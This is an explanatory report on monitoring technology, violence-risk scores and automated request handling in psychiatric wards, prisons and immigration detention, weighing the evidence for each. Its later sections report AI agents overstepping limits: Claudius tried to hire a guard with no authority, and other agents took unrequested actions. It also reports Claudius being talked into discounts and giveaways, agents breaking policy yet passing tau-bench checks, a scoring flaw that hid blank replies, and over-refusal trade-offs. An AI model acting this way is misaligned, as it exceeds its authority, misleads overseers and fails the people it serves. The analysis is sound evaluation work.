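The main argument for Oxevision is that ordinary checks are unpleasant. In high-secure hospitals, staff look through the window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology*, by Dewa and colleagues. A patient who spends nine hours in bed could be checked 36 times a night. The study links such checks to insomnia, agitation and suicidal behaviour, and adds that staff can still miss an emergency between checks. If Oxevision's camera can confirm that a patient is breathing, staff might let him sleep undisturbed.

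The evidence that this makes wards safer is poor. In *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 32 studies they could find of surveillance technology on psychiatric wards. They rated 16 as low quality, 5 as medium and 11 as high. Nine of the studies were about Oxevision. Eight of those nine reported conflicts of interest, such as funding from the manufacturer or authors who worked for it, and the same eight were rated low quality. The exception, by Dewa and colleagues, interviewed patients and staff, so it can't show whether Oxevision reduces harm.

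In July 2026 two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, gave evidence on 45 Oxevision papers to the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into deaths of mental health patients in Essex. They explained why it is risky to compare a ward before and after it installs a system. If a ward installs Oxevision in the same month that it fills its nursing vacancies, and self-harm then falls, nobody can tell whether the cameras or the new nurses reduced it. A study needs to compare the ward with similar wards, preferably several, that did not have the system over the same period.

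They concluded that the evidence gives "only limited and cautious support" for the system (quoted in Edwards, *Mental health services in Essex*). The system is technically feasible, but they found no strong independent evidence that it improves safety or saves money overall, and they called for independent randomised research.

Patients disagree about Oxevision. In the studies that Griffiths and colleagues reviewed, some felt safer, slept better or felt less dependent on staff. Patients in seclusion (alone in a locked room) said Oxevision helped them feel connected to others. Some forgot it was there. Before one trial began, one patient feared that the camera would give off harmful rays and another feared that it would control him. A ward can't dismiss such fears as irrational, since it exists to treat people who have them. In *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*, Dewa, Hafferty and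 colleagues (2026) acknowledge that patients in their own study described paranoia and anxiety.

NSUN adds that patients who find Oxevision reassuring often overestimate what it can do. A patient may agree to a camera because he thinks a nurse is watching through it, when the camera is only taking readings.

### Whether patients can refuse

Ellie, a patient, told Novara Media that she had "actively protested" against the camera in her room, and that staff told her she had "no choice" (*NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, 2026). In another case, the health ombudsman found that the Essex trust hadn't sought the consent of a patient, Miss B, or properly explained the system to her, the BBC reported in *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*. The trust apologised and said it was changing its policies.

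Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026) shows how much the rules vary between four other trusts:

| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| North East London | Seclusion rooms and suites where police bring people for assessment | On by default. In bedrooms, which no longer use it, the trust moved from no consent to opt-in |
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards | Opt-in, but clinicians can override a patient who lacks capacity to decide |
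| East London | Seclusion areas only | Not always sought, and patients need clinicians' agreement to opt out |
| South London and Maudsley | Nowhere since 2022 | Not sought when it was in use |

North East London's 2025 review found too little evidence that the system did what the trust wanted, and little evidence that patients' consent was informed, voluntary and free from coercion. The trust stopped using it in most wards, where patients could refuse it, but kept it in seclusion, where they can't. There is a case for keeping it there, because staff may be unable to enter a seclusion room safely to take someone's pulse. But a person in seclusion is least able to object if staff start relying on the camera too much.

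When staff do ask for consent, a sizeable minority of patients refuse. In one study reviewed by Griffiths and colleagues, 67 percent of patients on a women's ward and 76 percent on a men's ward consented. Staff left the system off for the rest, so a ward can use it without forcing everyone to take part.

A patient also needs an acceptable alternative. If refusing the camera means someone shines a torch through his window every 15 minutes, he may agree only to get some sleep. Another objection is that consent can't justify a system with no clear clinical purpose. "Consent is not a cure-all," says Harger, a critic quoted in Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (2026). Novara Media also reports that the manufacturer first marketed Oxevision for detention, including prisons and police custody, and that the Information Commissioner is investigating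 the company's handling of patient data.

In *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (February 2025), NHS England set out eight principles and asked clinicians to consider whether a technology is the most appropriate, effective and least restrictive way to care for a particular patient. That rules out the easiest policy, which is to switch it on in every room. The Royal College of Psychiatrists had made the same point in *Use of digital monitoring technology in mental health settings* (January 2025) and also called for independent research.

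NSUN says the principles are vague and don't oblige trusts to comply. The charity Rethink Mental Illness wanted trusts to pause Oxevision until they could show they were following the principles. In August 2025 the health regulator, the Care Quality Commission, told its inspectors what to look for on wards that use such systems, so trusts now face some outside scrutiny. In prisons, according to NSUN, the chief inspector had already described routine use of Oxevision as "intrusive and unnecessary" in 2023.

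### What happens when staff check less often

The manufacturers of OverWatch and Oxevision both present their systems as additions to ordinary care, and several trusts tell staff the same. If staff keep making every check, a sensor can help, and its only drawbacks are the loss of privacy and the distraction of false alarms. But patients then sleep no better, because staff still come to the door. For patients to sleep better, the ward has to check less often and rely on the sensor more.

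In an invented example, emergencies start at random times and are fatal unless someone arrives within 10 minutes. Staff who check every 15 minutes will reach 67 percent of emergencies in time (10 out of 15), while staff who check hourly will reach 17 percent (10 out of 60). The table shows the effect of adding a sensor that brings staff in time in either 90 or 50 percent of emergencies, with the checks as a backup for the rest.

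| Emergencies reached in time | Checks every 15 minutes | Checks every hour |
|---|---|---|
| No working sensor | 67% | 17% |
| Sensor brings timely help in 90% | 97% | 92% |
| Sensor brings timely help in 50% | 83% | 58% |

With the better sensor, the ward can cut its checks to one an hour, let patients sleep and still save more lives than before. If it cuts checks while using the worse sensor, more patients die than before. The new policy saves as many lives as the old one when the sensor brings timely help in 60 percent of emergencies. Reaching that figure depends on staff as well as the device. If a sensor detects 90 percent of emergencies but staff respond promptly to only three in five alerts, it brings timely help in only 54 percent of emergencies.

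On a night when the sensor fails (top row), the ward that kept its frequent checks drops from 97 to 67 percent, while the ward that cut them drops from 92 to 17. Staff in the studies reviewed by Griffiths and colleagues reported poor Wi-Fi and bad readings. When North East London assessed the risks in 2021, its list included wrong data on the screen, tampering, and staff who don't act on what they see. It judged them all acceptable while staff were still following the ordinary observation policy. A trust that later reduces its checks should repeat the assessment.

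A ward can guard against sensor failure by going back to frequent checks, but it then has to keep enough staff on duty to make them. Keeping those staff conflicts with the financial case for buying the system. Griffiths and colleagues found it unclear how Oxevision could cut costs while only supplementing care. According to Edwards, the Oxford statisticians thought it could probably save money by reducing one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff stays with a patient continuously.

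One cost study with a declared conflict of interest estimated that a patient in psychiatric intensive care costs £10,926, of which £9,943 pays for one-to-one observation and £319 for Oxevision. The system would pay for itself if it replaced roughly 3 percent of one-to-one observation. But a nurse in the room also talks to the patient and may notice that he has started giving away his belongings, which a pulse reading wouldn't show. Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* reports that lawyers for bereaved families fear staff will leave the watching to the "digital eye". In October 2025, counsel told the inquiry that its evidence would refer to inquests involving rooms with Oxevision. Those deaths show that having the system in the room isn't enough to keep someone alive, though they don't show that it contributed.

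The choice of sensor affects what staff can allow. Suppose a detainee asks for a curtain around his bunk because the corridor light keeps him awake. A curtain would block a camera's view, but a wristband would still measure his pulse. Staff could grant the request if they were worried only about his health. If they feared that he might hide a phone or dig at the wall, the wristband wouldn't detect this, and they would need to search the bunk from time to time.

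### Centaur and Hyperion in Greek asylum camps

Greece has used sensors in its asylum camps mainly for security. A system called Centaur connects a control room at the migration ministry in Athens to cameras, drones and software that analyses movement. Another system, Hyperion, controls the gates, where residents use a card and a fingerprint to go in and out.

In April 2024 the Greek data protection authority fined the ministry €175,000. It found that the ministry hadn't properly assessed the risks to people's data before introducing the systems, and hadn't cooperated fully with the investigation. It gave the ministry three months to comply with the law. The authority ruled on data protection, not on whether the systems make the camps safer.

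With a gate like Hyperion's, a sensor reading can also end up determining whether a resident gets through. If the gate can't read a resident's worn fingertip, she can't go to a medical appointment until someone overrides it, even though an officer who recognised her could have let her through. A camp that installs such gates needs staff nearby with the authority to open them.

### Scores that estimate future violence

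The Violence in Prisons Estimator estimates, for nearly every prisoner in England and Wales, how many violent incidents he is likely to be involved in over the next year. The Ministry of Justice's April 2025 transparency record, *HMPPS: Violence in Prisons Estimator*, lists the tool's inputs as the prisoner's age, his time in custody, the number and frequency of his recorded assaults there, and how recent the last one was.

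A score of 2 means that similar prisoners averaged two incidents in the following year, but that average can hide big differences. If one prisoner in ten has 20 incidents and the other nine have none, all ten may get a score of 2. An officer who takes the score to mean "this man will probably be violent twice" will be wrong about all ten.

The ministry chose a type of model whose workings staff can inspect, so they can see how much of a score comes from age and how much from past behaviour. The screen also displays a warning that the score may be less reliable for someone new to custody. The ministry says it prioritised fairness and clarity over predictive power. The model still uses age, so a 21-year-old can get a higher risk score than a 50-year-old with the same record. The ministry justifies this by saying that younger prisoners are statistically more violent.

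The ministry trained the model on prisoners from 2023 and tested it on prisoners from 2019. It reports that the model predicted significantly better than a prisoner's past assault rate did, but gives no accuracy figure. The test suggests that the same pattern held four years earlier, but staff need to know whether it will hold next year. Some men serving long sentences were probably in both groups, which would make the test easier. The ministry has committed to a formal review every 18 months and could publish how many incidents prisoners with each score later had.

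The score also depends on what officers write down. The ministry says prisons record violence to a high standard, but Shipley, in *Can AI prevent prison violence?*, says that data from prison staff is often very poor. If one wing records every scuffle and another records only injuries, two men who behave identically will get different scores. Supervising one man more closely could have the same effect, since officers would see more of what he does.

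The estimator guides supervision and support, and it also feeds into a tool that recommends a security category for each prisoner. A person always makes the final decision, and the prisoner can complain, go to the ombudsman or ask a court to review it. In the year to November 2024, staff used the tool for about 133,000 decisions, or some 360 a day. The ministry's record doesn't include how often staff rejected the tool's recommendation. If they almost never do, human review adds little.

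Security categories exist largely to prevent escapes, and a prisoner who is planning to escape has good reason to stay out of fights, so he will look safer on a violence score every month. The score is useful for deciding who should share a cell, but it is weak evidence about who can be trusted outside the prison.

### Michigan's pilot and Serco's ratings

Cartwright reports that Michigan currently reviews prisoners' security levels at set intervals, but that the tool in its December pilot will use data it can analyse continuously. This could help a man who has behaved well since his last review, but it could also unsettle him if he can lose his place on a college course mid-term because of a single report.

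The department's claim that predictions will be about 30 percent more accurate could mean several things. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prisoners will be violent, and the old method identifies 50 of them. A tool that is 30 percent better might identify 65. Or suppose the old method misjudges 200 of the 1,000. A 30 percent reduction in errors would bring that down to 140, but the department could achieve this by wrongly flagging fewer peaceful prisoners, without identifying any more violent ones. A tool that labelled everybody peaceful would make only 100 errors, half as many as the old method, but would be useless because it would identify no violent prisoners. The department says it will use the pilot to find out how well the tool works, so it should publish separate figures for violent prisoners missed and peaceful prisoners wrongly flagged.

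In Australia, the contractor Serco used a security risk assessment tool in immigration detention that rated each detainee's risk from low to extreme, based on factors such as criminal history and incidents in detention. The ratings influenced where staff housed people and whether they handcuffed them on trips outside, such as doctor's visits. The Australian Human Rights Commission criticised the assessments for leading to unnecessary restrictions. A detainee who avoids the doctor because he doesn't want to sit in a waiting room in handcuffs misses medical care because of his security rating.

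### How one score changes many permissions

A Michigan prisoner who moves to a lower security level gets more access to job training and higher education, and more freedom to move, without requesting each one separately. Suppose a man has 8 standing permissions and a lower score brings him 12 more. The number of pairs that could combine into a capability leak rises from 28 to 190 in a day. The people who designed the level presumably considered its permissions together, but they couldn't have known that this man was already allowed to keep a tablet or sit alone in a quiet room.

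If a prisoner's risk score is too high, he may lose his job and his course, and perhaps be moved to a prison further from his family. The officers who take these things away don't have to decide that he shouldn't have them.

Prisons will hear much more about risk scores that were too low than about scores that were too high. If a man with a low score attacks someone, the prison will investigate. If a peaceful man gets a high score, he stays in strict conditions, nothing happens, and staff may conclude that the conditions are working. He can't show that he would have behaved well with more freedom, because he never gets any. Over time, managers will be tempted to raise all scores.

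Staff can limit the damage by treating the level as a starting point. When a man's level drops, they could let him move around unescorted for two weeks before giving him a job with access to tools. When it rises, they could ask which permissions the new information concerns. A fight over a debt may be a reason to move him to another wing, but it has no bearing on his phone calls to his daughter.

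Some secure hospitals in England have used a sensor to support a single permission in this way. A patient who is starting to take leave can agree to wear a GPS tracker on his ankle, and staff get an alert if he enters an area they have ruled out. Griffiths and colleagues found two studies of these trackers, one of which put the cost at £286 per patient over three months, which would pay for less than five hours of an escort's time. The trackers were meant to let patients have more leave and to reduce the number who abscond. Griffiths and colleagues rated both studies as low quality, so hospitals that try the trackers should record how much leave patients get and how many abscond.

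## Experiments on automated request handling

In some British prisons, a man who wants a visit or a different job enters his request at a kiosk on his wing. Corrective Services NSW's *Implementing digital technologies in prisons* reports that two prisons in New South Wales have given people tablets for contacting their families and reaching services. The kiosks handle requests by following fixed rules. A language model could also read a request in the person's own words and compare it with a policy, but it might give way when someone keeps asking for an exception. Researchers have studied kiosks in real prisons, but the most useful experiments on language models took place in simulated customer service and in an office shop.

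### Kiosks and a telephone assistant

Before kiosks, a prisoner wrote his request on paper and an officer carried it to the right department, which could take days. Officers could handle more than a thousand sheets a week for shop orders alone. At a kiosk, the prisoner picks toiletries from a list, and the software takes the money from his account and prints a receipt. He can also apply for a course, a job or a health appointment, but the software only delivers the form, and a member of staff decides.

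England also has a voice assistant called Luna, which takes calls to the Prison Enquiry Centre from prisoners' friends and families who have "how to" questions about five prisons. According to the Ministry of Justice's *PolyAI / Luna*, a record from September 2026, the software transcribes what a caller says, matches it to a question on a fixed list and plays the approved answer. It transfers the call to a person if nothing matches, if the caller asks for one, or if it detects a word that could signal a safety concern.

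Luna makes no decisions about prisoners, and it may help with urgent calls. When staff answered every call, a frightened relative could wait in the queue behind someone with a routine question. But a mother might ask how to send her son money and mention that he owes people on his wing and won't leave his cell. If none of her words are on the trigger list, Luna will only tell her how to send money. Managers review how often the software recognises a question and how often it hands a call over, and this call would look like a success on both measures.

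The Ministry of Justice lists this kind of failure among the tool's risks. It matters more as the service grows from about 2,900 calls a month now to the roughly 60,000 the ministry expects. Suppose one call in 1,000 raises a safety concern and Luna catches 90 percent of them. It would miss about one every three or four months now, and about six a month at the higher volume. To find the missed calls, someone has to listen to a sample of those that Luna seemed to handle without trouble.

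### Whether kiosks improve behaviour

In *The Effect of Digital Technology on Prisoner Behavior and Re-offending*, McDougall, Pearson and colleagues studied 13 British prisons, most of them private, that installed kiosks at different times between 2007 and 2014. They thought kiosks might reduce conflict, because prisoners often blamed officers for lost forms and slow answers.

Their 2017 study had a stepped-wedge design, in which every prison eventually gets the kiosks but on a different date. Until then, each prison serves as a comparison for those that already have them. If disciplinary cases fall in each prison just after its kiosks arrive, but not in the others at the same time, a change in national policy is unlikely to be the cause. In a full stepped-wedge trial, researchers set the dates at random, but McDougall and colleagues had to use the dates on which prisons happened to install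 the kiosks.

In the ten prisons with enough data, disciplinary cases fell significantly after installation, but it's less clear how long this lasted. McDougall and colleagues report in their results that cases rose again by about 4 percent a year, and at that pace the improvement would take more than a decade to disappear. In their discussion, however, they write that the effect lasted two years before cases returned to their previous level.

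The researchers had reoffending data for only seven prisons. They compared people released 6 to 12 months before the kiosks arrived with people released 6 to 12 months afterwards, and adjusted for how likely each group was to reoffend. Reoffending within a year fell by 5.36 percent, compared with 0.78 percent in similar prisons without kiosks. But the prisons with kiosks started with more reoffending, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. The researchers also couldn't follow individuals, so they couldn't tell whether the people who used the kiosks most were the ones who didn't reoffend.

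In one prison, 743 of 1,389 prisoners answered a survey about their new kiosks. Of these, 55 percent felt they had more control over their lives, and 93 percent found the kiosks easy to use. However, they took the survey on the kiosks, so it would have missed anyone who couldn't use one. On one wing of the prison, about 90 percent of log-ons were to check an account balance. If kiosks did reduce conflict, they may have done so mainly by sparing officers and prisoners hundreds of small errands, which is little evidence of how well they would handle harder requests, such as one for a private room.

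Palmer, Hatcher and Tonkin (2020), in *Evaluation of digital technology in prisons*, found no link between new technology and proven disciplinary cases, self-harm or staff sickness. They studied seven public prisons with the technology and, for some questions, compared them with four without it. Only three of the seven had kiosks, and the other four had mainly put telephones in cells, so this is weak evidence against kiosks. They didn't look at reoffending.

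Other changes at the time also make their results hard to interpret. The prison service was recruiting 2,500 more officers and giving prisoners key workers, while violence and self-harm were rising across the country. The Ministry of Justice (2020) had ruled out a randomised trial in its contract notice. Only a third of the 2,750 prisoners who received a survey returned it.

The interviews are more informative. Prisoners liked being able to see that a request had reached the right department, but the survey found no sign that they thought answers came faster. A prison can provide such a record without AI. People became frustrated when the kiosks or phones broke down, and Palmer and colleagues thought the prisons' backup plans were too weak.

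The telephones also had mixed effects on security. One prisoner said that when cells had no phones, "the first thing I'd do was buy a mobile phone". A legal phone whose calls staff can monitor is much safer than a smuggled one, so the cell phones probably helped containment. But they came with short leads, so prisoners took cable from workshops, spliced it together and traded it. Staff also had more calls to monitor.

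Kiosks can also create capability leaks. In the surveyed prison, staff trained some prisoners to help others use the kiosks. A helper may see how much money another man has and when his family is visiting. That could be useful to someone collecting debts, although the prison only meant to help people who struggle with screens. It might be safer for staff to help with anything that shows an account.

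### A simulated customer who wants an exception

Unlike a kiosk with a fixed list of choices, a language model lets someone explain a problem that isn't on the list, and also lets him argue. Researchers use τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a family of tests from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, to test how models handle such conversations.

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had one language model play a customer with hidden instructions about who it was and what it wanted. One customer was "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The model under test played the company's agent and had a written policy, a database and tools for changing it. When the conversation ended, a program compared the database with the one correct result and checked whether the agent had given the customer any information the task required.

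In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbids. The agent has to refuse, then offer to cancel the ticket and book another flight. An AI handling detainees' requests would need the same skill. If a detainee can't have the interview room on Sunday, the AI should check whether he could have it on Saturday.

Checking the final database suits custody well because staff need to know which permissions a person ended up with. But an agent can break policy and still pass this check. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could return a customer's order without asking for the required confirmation and still pass. Similarly, a handler that books the quiet room before the nurse has agreed would pass if she would have said yes.

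### Why average success isn't enough

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so Yao and colleagues run each task several times. If a model succeeds in c of n trials, the chance that k trials picked at random are all successes is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from c. They average this over all the tasks and call the result pass^k. For example, a model that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a success rate of 75 percent, but the chance that four trials picked at random are all successes is 15 ÷ 70, or about 21 percent.

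In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 percent of the shop tasks on average, but it succeeded in all eight trials of a task only about 25 percent of the time.

Repeated trials in customer service are mostly a way to measure how erratic a model is, but in custody they also reflect how people behave, because people there make the same request again and again. Suppose a handler wrongly grants a forbidden request 5 percent of the time, and a man asks every week for 20 weeks. If each answer is independent, he has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one yes (1 − 0.95^20), and one is enough if it gives him a standing permission.

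In an emergency, by contrast, a man with chest pain may send only one message. If the handler recognises 95 percent of such messages, it still misses one person in 20.

Inconsistent answers can also look like favouritism, for example if two men with the same migraines ask for the quiet room and only one gets it.

### How well models do in 2026

Models now do much better on the original tasks. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a Japanese version of τ-bench. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 90.7 percent of airline tasks, 84.5 percent of shop tasks and 99.4 percent of tasks about faulty phones, averaged over three trials.

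These tasks come with a short, tidy policy, but a detention centre has national standards, local rules, medical instructions and many notices. A closer comparison is the test in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which is built around an imaginary bank with about 700 linked documents. Each task requires information from 18.6 of them on average, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*.

| Model on the banking tasks | Average success | Success in all four trials |
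|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, the best in March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, later in 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty, since the best average score at launch was about 40 percent even when the researchers gave the model the relevant ones. Scores have risen since, and Qwen3.8 Max ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3 percent.

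GPT-5.5 got about a fifth of the tasks right every time, and got some others right only sometimes. A detention centre could let software handle the kinds of request it always gets right and leave the rest to staff. The centre would first have to test the software on the centre's own rules to find out which kinds those are.

Sierra also describes two behaviours that would matter in custody. Stronger models searched the documents again when a customer mentioned something new, such as a medical emergency, while weaker ones kept following their original plan. Many models also completed the customer's request and then took extra actions without permission, such as reporting a fraud when the customer only needed a new card. If a detainee asked for ten more minutes on the phone and the handler also booked him a private room, he would gain a capability he hadn't asked for.

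### Other languages and noisy phone lines

Many people in immigration detention don't speak the language of the staff. Yano and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 95.1 percent of the time on airline tasks in English and 85.4 percent on equivalent tasks in Japanese. On phone-fault tasks it did better in Japanese, but another model, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 92.7 percent in English to 64.6 percent in Japanese. A centre therefore can't assume that a system that handles requests well in English will also do so in Tigrinya.

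Mismatched names caused some of the trouble. In the version translated only by machine, customers' names were in Japanese script in the conversation but in English in the database, so the agent couldn't find the customers. The same thing could happen to a detainee who spells his name differently from the officer who recorded it at intake. The handler might then fail to find his record and miss that he is diabetic.

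Yano and colleagues also found a flaw in the original scoring. The test retried blank replies and excluded the trial if they stayed blank. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half of its 150 airline trials this way and still scored 93.3 percent. When the researchers counted these trials as failures, it scored 28.7 percent. In custody, a vendor that excluded blank replies could report excellent results even if half the detainees got no answer to their requests.

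Speech is harder still. In *τ-Voice*, a version of the test with 278 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 85 percent by text, while voice agents succeeded in 31 to 51 percent with clear sound. With accents, background noise and interruptions, voice agents succeeded in 26 to 38 percent, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, published in March 2026. They often misheard a name or an email address when checking the caller's identity, and then couldn't do anything else. Prison wings are noisy, so a voice agent handling requests would need testing on a wing with its usual background noise.

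### Real people are harder to serve

Language models play the customers in most of these tests, and they are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people who played the same customers in 165 tasks. The models gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they changed course instead of objecting. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

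Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator resembled a real person. The best scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulators also rated the agents more favourably than people did, so a detention centre shouldn't use one language model to judge whether another has treated detainees well.

Even the real people were easier for the agent to help than detainees would be. They were paid volunteers who had read a clear description of the customer's problem, and they lost nothing if the agent got it wrong. A detainee may write only "need room, head bad", which could mean that he has a migraine or that someone hit him.

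### The shopkeeper that couldn't refuse a discount

*Project Vend* describes an experiment in early 2025 in which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered employees' messages on Slack.

Employees persuaded Claudius to issue numerous discount codes. Others cited those discounts to get their own prices lowered, and Claudius gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered staff 25 percent off when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

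AI researchers call this tendency to give way to the user sycophancy. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. Claudius could refuse requests that looked plainly harmful, such as orders for sensitive items or requests for dangerous instructions. It was worse at refusing small favours that each seemed reasonable, and most accommodations are of that kind. More generally, a model can give in to a request it first refused if the user keeps asking.

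The most worrying part for custody is that people used earlier discounts to argue for new ones. At Whitemoor prison, officers who had been conditioned by prisoners allowed one window covering, which led to others. A detainee who tells a handler that his neighbour got a private call may be telling the truth, and fairness may require giving him one too. But the neighbour may have had a medical reason that the handler shouldn't reveal, or the call may have been allowed by mistake.

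### What made the shopkeeper firmer

The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The company used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, which let it keep customer records and always showed it what it had paid for an item. Its instructions also required it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Anthropic considers these required procedures among the most effective changes and credits better instructions with reducing unwise discounts.

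It also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so the shop lost money in other ways. Seymour approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

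A detention centre could easily make the same mistake by having a second copy of its handler approve the first's decisions. Tracking only one kind of concession would also give the centre misleading figures. A handler told to grant fewer private calls might grant more visits to the quiet room, where a man with the tablet could call just as privately.

Claudius still accepted claims it should have checked. During a vote on a name for the manager, an employee said, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for one option. Claudius accepted this, then mistakenly announced that a member of staff had been elected as the actual chief executive. In custody, a handler that acted on a false claim that a nurse had approved a request would be a confused deputy.

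In another case, an employee reported thefts, and Claudius tried to hire him as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. It backed off when a colleague pointed this out. Limiting its tools would have been a better safeguard than relying on someone to notice.

The shop was a demonstration, and Anthropic changed many things at once, so nobody can say how much each change helped. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts by then, which may explain some of the improvement. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, would probably run the shop better.

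### How to be firm without refusing too much

Anthropic could safely make Claudius stricter because refusing an employee a discount does no harm, but refusing a detainee his inhaler may. Any change that makes a handler refuse more of the dangerous requests is likely to make it refuse more of the harmless ones too, which researchers call over-refusal. People also over-refuse, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did when they saw more context.

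A single success rate can hide this problem completely. In an invented example, a centre receives 1,000 messages. Staff should grant 960 of them and refuse 30, and the other 10 are emergencies that need a person at once. One handler is lenient and the other is cautious:

| | Lenient handler | Cautious handler |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0 of 960 | 48 of 960 |
| Unsafe requests wrongly granted | 15 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
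| Emergencies missed | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Overall success | 98.0% | 94.9% |

The lenient handler has the better average, although it misses half the emergencies and grants half the unsafe requests. The cautious handler is safer, but it refuses 48 people who have good reasons for their requests. If it sent every proposed refusal to an officer instead, the officer would have 75 to read and could correct all 48 mistakes. At five minutes each, this would take a little over six hours.

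### What carries over to custody

A model's failures in a shop are more informative for prisons than its successes. If colleagues can get a model to give away a metal cube by joking with it, a desperate or determined person in custody can probably talk a similar model into allowing a private call. But a model that correctly serves 90 percent of polite imaginary customers may do much worse with frightened or angry people.

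How high a score is good enough depends on the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic could easily absorb the loss on a few metal cubes, and an airline can refund a wrong booking, but a wrong entry in a prison's records might free someone by mistake, and a missed medical message might lead to a prisoner's death. Other custody tasks, such as telling someone what's for dinner, are as harmless as anything in a shop, and a centre can hold those to an ordinary standard.

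People's motives differ as well. Anthropic's employees tested Claudius for fun and eventually got bored. Most detainees would be easier to handle, since they only want what they ask for. But a few would have months to experiment and a great deal to gain, and they could tell each other which wording works. Results averaged over all detainees would mostly reflect the honest majority.

Literacy and confidence affect who benefits. Someone who struggles to write may be refused a request that would be granted to a fluent writer with the same need, because the fluent writer can give the handler a fuller and more persuasive account. *The development of Launchpad in relation to digital literacy* (Ministry of Justice, 2025), research on a newer digital programme in English prisons, includes digital apathy and resistance among its themes. A prison that moves all requests to a screen would need another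 way for people to ask, such as an officer who fills in the form.

A company notices the lost sale when a customer who gets a bad answer goes to another shop, but a detainee has nowhere else to go. If he gives up, the centre receives fewer requests and complaints, and its managers may conclude that the system is working.

The kiosk studies took place in real prisons, so their findings carry over more directly, but only to software that works like a kiosk. They give some support for letting people order their own shopping and track their requests, and none for letting a language model decide who may move around alone. On the present evidence, a centre could reasonably let a model answer questions about visiting hours and draft replies for officers, but it shouldn't let one refuse a request or relax a security rule by itself.

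### What a custody test would measure

A good test would use real past requests, with names removed, in the languages people in custody speak. Officers, nurses and people who used to be in custody would separately write down the right answer to each, with "ask a human" as an option. When they disagree, as staff might about turning off the ward television during a match, the handler should pass the request to staff, and the test should count that as correct instead of requiring one of their answers.

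People would then play the detainees, since simulated ones are too cooperative. Former prisoners would be good at this, and they could refuse to take part more freely than current prisoners. Some would make honest requests, and others would spend several weeks trying to win an exception. Researchers would run each request many times, with different spellings, by text and by voice. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, a relative of τ-bench that already varies customers' personalities and includes remote healthcare, so researchers could build on it.

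The results would need at least these separate figures:

- harmless requests that the handler wrongly refused, or answered so unclearly that the person gave up
- unsafe requests that it granted on any attempt
- emergencies that it missed, and how long the others took to reach a person
- messages that got no reply
- combinations of permissions that nobody decided to grant

Each figure should be reported separately for each language and for people who write poorly. The test should also include combinations of requests, such as the tablet, the quiet room and the homework. A handler with no record of earlier permissions can't pass these, even if it understands each request well.

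Measuring how often a handler misses emergencies takes many test cases. If a handler misses none of 100 test emergencies, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.3 percent, researchers would need about 1,000 emergencies without a miss. Some of the emergency messages should not look urgent, such as a request for a second blanket from a man who is shivering because he has a fever.

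The centre should give its current staff the same test. Officers lose forms, misread handwriting and have bad days, so an automated handler with a few faults might still be an improvement. It might also be worse, because it can't see a man's physical condition, such as whether he is shaking.

After that, the handler could run alongside staff for a few months, proposing answers that nobody sees until the officer has decided. This is safe, but it can't show how people behave once they know they're dealing with software. To study that, the centre could introduce the handler on one wing at a time, in random order, as in a full stepped-wedge trial. Researchers would compare self-harm, disciplinary cases, security incidents and visits to the nurse before and after the handler was introduced. They would also need to interview the people who had stopped sending requests.

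## Outcomes and interviews: what refusal, delay and escape cost

Wrongly granting a request can help someone in custody escape, while wrongly refusing one or answering it too late can leave them ill, desperate or dead. Official counts cover both kinds of harm but rarely show which decision led to it.

### The latest counts

The table covers prisons in England and Wales. The figures for people leaving custody come from the prison and probation service, HMPPS (2026). The figures for deaths and self-harm come from the Ministry of Justice, as reported in the Howard League's *More people were recalled to prison than released* (2026). The self-harm rate in *Safety in Custody Statistics, England and Wales* (2026) implies a prison population of about 87,000.

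| What happened | Number | Twelve months to |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes from inside a prison | 0 | March 2026 |
| Escapes from escorts | 14 | March 2026 |
| Absconding from open conditions | 78 | March 2026 |
| Failures to return from temporary release | 51 | March 2026 |
| Releases in error | 192 | March 2026 |
| Deaths from all causes | 360 | September 2026 |
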